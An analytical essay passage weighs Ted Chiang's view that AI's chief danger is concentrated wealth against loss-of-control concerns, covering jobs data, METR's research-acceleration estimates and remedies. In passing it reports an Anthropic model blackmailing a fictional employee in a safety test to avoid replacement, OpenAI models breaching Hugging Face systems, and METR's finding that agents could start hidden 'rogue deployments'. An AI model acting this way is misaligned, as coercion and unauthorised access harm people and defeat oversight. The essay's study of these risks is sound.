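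The fall in departures makes the cause harder to identify. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill, so hiring drops even if AI has replaced nobody. Weak hiring may also reduce departures, because people who see few openings elsewhere stay where they are. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that firms reporting intensive use of AI do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This is evidence against large-scale replacement so far, but it is not decisive, because growing firms may adopt AI sooner and their growth could conceal the jobs it removes.

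In Canada the link to AI is weaker still. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They warned that they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes or the trade dispute with the United States. Later in 2026, Statistics Canada reported little evidence that AI had caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that Canadian businesses have been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada their staff numbers had not changed.

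The Bank of Canada did find that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups of occupations have left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. This resembles the American pattern of weak hiring without extra dismissals. However, the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI may explain only part of the difference.

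If AI were the main cause, its effects should be clearest where people use it most. In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. Yet researchers there who compared young people in more and less exposed occupations found no evidence that AI made them particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). Chiang might reply that Norway is the kind of society where he expects technology to do less harm. The study can't show whether this explains the result, because Norway differs from the United States in many ways besides its welfare state and labour laws.

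### From jobs to the capital share

Even a perfect measure of AI's effect on employment would not show who gains from it. The workers' share of income is pay per worker multiplied by the number of workers, divided by output. Job statistics give only the number of workers. If AI raises output while pay and the number of workers stay the same, the owners' share rises without anyone losing a job. Chiang's prediction that AI will enrich owners could therefore be right even without mass unemployment.

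The job shortfall in the American and French data doesn't prove that AI enriches owners either. When a firm hires fewer beginners, the money it saves can go to shareholders, to the remaining staff or to customers through lower prices.

Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report on a French survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were already using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, firms expected larger gains in productivity and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant cut in their selling prices. If all of that happened and wages didn't rise to match, most of the savings would go to owners, as Chiang predicts.

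But the respondents made these forecasts without knowing what their competitors would do. Each firm may expect to hold its prices and then find that a rival with the same software has lowered its own. The savings could also go to the companies that sell the AI, which would still enrich owners, but not those who answered the survey.

A rise in the national capital share would not prove that AI was responsible, since higher rents or weaker competition in industries that barely use AI can also raise it. The measure also doesn't show how many people own the capital or how much control they have over it. Workers with pension funds are owners too, and a founder with special voting shares can control a company while owning only a small part of it. A closer test of Chiang's prediction would compare changes in profits and pay at firms that use AI heavily with those at similar firms that don't.

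## Is loss of control a distraction from concentrated wealth, or part of the same problem?

Chiang's prediction about wealth can be checked against figures on pay and profits, but those figures cannot show whether he is right to dismiss the idea of machines with goals of their own. He explained his doubts about such machines at greater length in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker* and a June 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*.

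### Can AI speed up its own development?

In his 2021 essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", Chiang rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a program designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he compared this idea to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God alone. He granted that people could improve a general-purpose system to some extent. But he doubted that anyone could keep optimising it for every possible situation, including ones it had never encountered, and he thought an explosion required essentially unlimited improvement. The reply *Until Its Time Comes* adds that Chiang does believe in this kind of self-improvement, but in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals.

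METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October 2026. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times the old one.

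The acceleration estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

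Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly credit AI for the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

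None of this refutes what Chiang wrote in his 2021 essay. Anthropic's models work alongside hundreds of researchers and a great many chips, which is closer to his picture of a civilisation improving its tools than to a program rewriting itself alone. But people could lose control without a solitary program or limitless improvement, if AI improves faster than they learn to supervise it. A company that halves its development time also has half as long to find out what each new model does. Even if extra computing power is bringing diminishing returns, as Chiang told Crockett, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so progress has other sources.

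### Fictional characters with real tools

Chiang's *Atlantic* essay, "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious", is about a different question. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarises its main argument. A language model asked to continue a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write both parts, but nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang thinks nothing fundamental changes when the speakers are a helpful chatbot and a user, and a human types the user's lines. In his view, the chatbot is as fictional as Caesar. He reads the 84-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have as a character sheet for a role-playing game. In a passage quoted by Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, he adds that anyone open to conscious language models should be equally open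 to dormant consciousnesses in Word documents that contain a conversation.

80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* replies that an actor playing Caesar does feel something, though not what Caesar felt. It adds that a running model is constantly processing information, unlike a static Word file. *Somewhat Contra Ted Chiang on AI Consciousness* accepts Chiang's conclusion and finds the role-playing comparison useful, but denies that the comparison proves anything about consciousness.

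The outcome of this argument hardly matters for the question of control. Misalignment concerns the goals a system pursues, and people can detect those from its behaviour by changing its circumstances and seeing which result it keeps working towards. A chess program feels nothing about winning, yet it will find a way round almost any defence. A language model playing a dishonest employee can do real damage if someone has connected it to the company's email and bank account. Chiang's comparison with a character sheet describes the difficulty quite well, since Anthropic has written a part for Claude and needs to know whether Claude will stay in character when nobody is watching.

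The worry about loss of control now rests partly on evidence from real systems. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents used inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) object to the word "rogue". They discuss an Anthropic model that, in a safety test, blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI models that breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an instruction when carrying it out became absurd. In their view, language models cannot do this because they are "plot extenders", which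 continue a story from within and never notice that it has stopped making sense. They conclude that an all-powerful general intelligence that mindlessly follows a command is a contradiction, and that the incidents show only the limits of AI's generality.

This is close to Chiang's 2017 point that the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight. But he said the same of corporations, and they have become very powerful without it. A system that cannot question its instructions may still be capable enough to break into another company's computers, whatever people call the event. A future machine that could question its plans and adopt new ones as its own would be no less worrying, because it would have the kind of independent goals that AI safety researchers fear, and its makers might not like the ones it chose.

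In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) responds to a related argument, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise it is wrong to kill people for paperclips. He says this confuses facts with values, since the machine might fully understand that people think it wrong and still not care. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. He concedes that nobody has proved the thesis with mathematical rigour, but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

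### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

The science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), on his blog Pluralistic. He does not think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He fears instead that a salesman will persuade your boss to replace you with an AI that can't do your job. When the investment bubble bursts, the AI will disappear too, and by then the people who knew how to do the work will have scattered. Chiang made much the same forecast in his NPR interview.

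Doctorow was writing after a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI. Bengio insisted that if superhuman AI was even possible, it was irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this sounded like Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they lose little if they are wrong and gain infinitely if they are right. He asked how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. He wrote that investors have already spent $1.4 trillion without producing a god, and that someone can always say the next trillion will do it.

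That is a good question for investors, but Bengio was asking for precautions, and he can want those without wanting more money spent on more powerful AI. The comparison with Pascal also depends on the chance of catastrophe being tiny, and Häggström gives ordinary reasons to think it isn't. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if it had found the best possible design. Once machines can do AI research as well as people, progress could become much faster.

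Doctorow also calls limited liability companies artificial lifeforms that have escaped human control. Alexander's objection to Chiang applies here too, because the existence of one such lifeform is no evidence that a second would be harmless.

Häggström looks at the evidence on whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The dispute is mostly between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics, a field concerned with problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation. If the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, more attention to one field would mean less for the other. But alarm about extinction might also make people think harder about AI in general. Two open letters in spring 2023 brought AI safety a great deal of publicity, and Häggström cites a study by Grunewald which found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially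 over the rest of that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with AI ethics problems.

Häggström does not call this evidence conclusive. ChatGPT's popularity could have raised interest in both fields at once. The studies also measured concern about AI ethics, while Chiang is concerned with the distribution of wealth and power. Action on that may be limited by how much time legislators have. A parliament that spends a year on a law about extinction has less time for one about monopolies, even if voters have become more worried about both.

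Häggström says that calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. One of his guesses about why is that people who see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He admits that these guesses are the most speculative part of his essay. They also have the same weakness as Chiang's diagnosis of projection, because a person can hold a correct belief for a bad psychological reason.

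### Profit as a cause of danger

Garrison Lovely, the former McKinsey consultant from whose essay Chiang borrowed a phrase, takes the danger of extinction seriously and blames much of it on the pursuit of profit. In a 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he argued that companies spend far more on making AI capable, independent and profitable than on making it safe, partly because an obedient machine that could do any job would be the ideal worker, with no wages, breaks or union. He added that by the time such a system was powerful enough to threaten people, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and switching it off would be about as hard as closing the New York Stock Exchange. His friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. This doesn't reassure Lovely, because it means that AI is being built by a system that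 nobody fully controls either.

One reader objected that the economic system explains little. The Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and was no more careful with dangerous technology than capitalist countries, as the Chernobyl disaster showed. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities for reasons of security and national strength. An AI race might therefore happen even in a world without shareholders.

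Lovely replied that he was describing the world as it is and making few claims about how another system would behave. But he thought firms had stronger reasons to hurry than governments. A firm that automates its workforce can greatly increase its profits and leave the rest of society to bear the risk, while a government must also consider stability and popular support. The reader agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but didn't think the effect was large enough to make capitalism the main way of understanding the risk.

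The exchange supports a moderate claim that profit and rivalry between states both hasten AI development, so a reform that removed only the profit motive would slow the race without ending it. Even this matters for Chiang's argument, because it makes concentrated wealth part of the explanation for loss of control. Critics of corporate power then have a reason to take the danger seriously and to count it among the risks companies impose on everyone else.

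### If the machines obey

People could also lose control of their society to concentrated wealth, even if AI systems follow their instructions. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, argues that AI could erode democracy by working as intended. He borrows the example of California's mechanical tomato harvester from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The harvester worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

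Butterick accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI will make most people materially better off. He expects AI companies to hand out the benefits themselves, much as employers in nineteenth-century company towns provided housing and shops. People without jobs would come to rely on these companies for basic needs and would side with them against the government. Because the US constitution protects free speech, the government can't cut off someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it, but a private company could cut off its critics. Workers in earlier conflicts with industry could strike as well as vote, but people whom nobody needs to employ could only vote.

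The government would become dependent on AI companies too. Butterick notes that income taxes supplied 48% of US federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes 36%. If all that money came from wages and everyone earned the same, 30% unemployment would cut federal revenue by about a quarter. The government would have to replace the money by taxing AI companies, which would give it a strong interest in keeping them happy.

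Economists call a version of this problem the resource curse. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to tax their citizens, and so less need to listen to them. Butterick's examples include the Gulf monarchies, which provide generous benefits but are not democracies, and Venezuela, which was a stable democracy for decades before Hugo Chávez used oil money to consolidate his power. Norway fits his argument less well, because it has saved more than $2 trillion from oil and remains a robust democracy. Butterick points to its high dropout rates and looser public finances, but these are much milder problems than dictatorship. Norway's experience suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can make a large difference.

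Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine had used the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays from within the debate on AI safety. They argue that states and companies fund schools and hospitals and treat people decently partly because they need healthy, educated workers. If AI can do nearly all the work, that reason disappears, and the powerful can neglect everyone else without losing much. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and then to replace staff further up. The weak hiring of young people in the American payroll data at least resembles the first step.

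*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the reasoning from the economy to culture and government. These systems serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People can steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to operate them. A government that orders something monstrous depends on soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. As AI takes over such roles, the systems need people less, and people also become less able to steer them. For instance, a company with few human employees or customers would use its money to influence laws, and those laws would make it harder for people to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control without any sudden seizure of power.

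Much of this resembles Chiang's argument. In both works the danger comes from ordinary incentives, and perfectly obedient AI doesn't remove it. But Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect AI to become good enough to replace most human work, while Chiang expected companies to discover too late how poorly it performed. They also disagree with him about who benefits. In Chiang's account, owners gain at workers' expense. Kulveit and colleagues allow that owners may lose as well, because shareholders control a company only on paper if they don't understand how its AI runs it and can't slow it down without losing to competitors. Butterick expects many owners to lose much sooner. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with software has nothing its rivals can't buy from the same supplier, so the profits move to the AI companies.

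### Which remedies serve both concerns?

Some policies would reduce both dangers, while others would reduce one and leave the other alone or make it worse.

| Policy | Effect on concentrated wealth and power | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection of AI companies | Exposes conduct that owners would hide | Exposes dangerous behaviour by models |
| Making companies pay for damage | Stops owners passing costs to the public | Gives them a reason to test more carefully |
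| Taxing AI profits and sharing the money | Reduces inequality directly | Little |
| Research on making AI obey | Little, or strengthens the owners | Reduces the danger directly |
| Breaking up AI companies | Spreads ownership | May speed up the race |
| A single state-run AI project | Concentrates power | May slow the race |

Inspection is probably the easiest measure for both camps to support. The redactions in METR's assessment show why it would need legal force. Anthropic withheld evidence to protect its position against competitors, which deprived the public of information about how quickly a possibly dangerous technology was advancing. McKinsey's secrecy about its clients also protected a business and kept information from outsiders who might have objected.

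The method of sharing AI's profits matters. Butterick prefers taxes to a proposal for the US government to buy shares in AI companies. The government can collect a tax without paying anything first, but if it owned shares, it would lose money whenever it regulated the companies strictly. Buying shares could therefore spread AI's profits a little more widely while weakening the authority best placed to prevent a loss of control.

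Doctorow and Bengio disagreed about almost everything else, but they found a remedy they could share. Bengio wants an international organisation to build AI as a public good that anyone can inspect. Doctorow wants publicly available replacements for the American software that other countries depend on, partly because a US president could order companies to switch it off. He proposed building these first, and promised that if the "evil god" still threatened afterwards, he would help to mobilise the same people against it. The offer is generous, but it deals with corporate power first, and people can't wait for that work to finish if they think Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year has even a modest chance of being right.

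The last two rows of the table contain the most serious conflict. If powerful AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, there is a case for restricting it to very few people, but those few could then do as they liked with everyone else. Drago and Laine want to avoid that choice by developing technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that ordinary people can safely have powerful AI too. The defences would have to be ready in time, because a model that anyone can download cannot be recalled.
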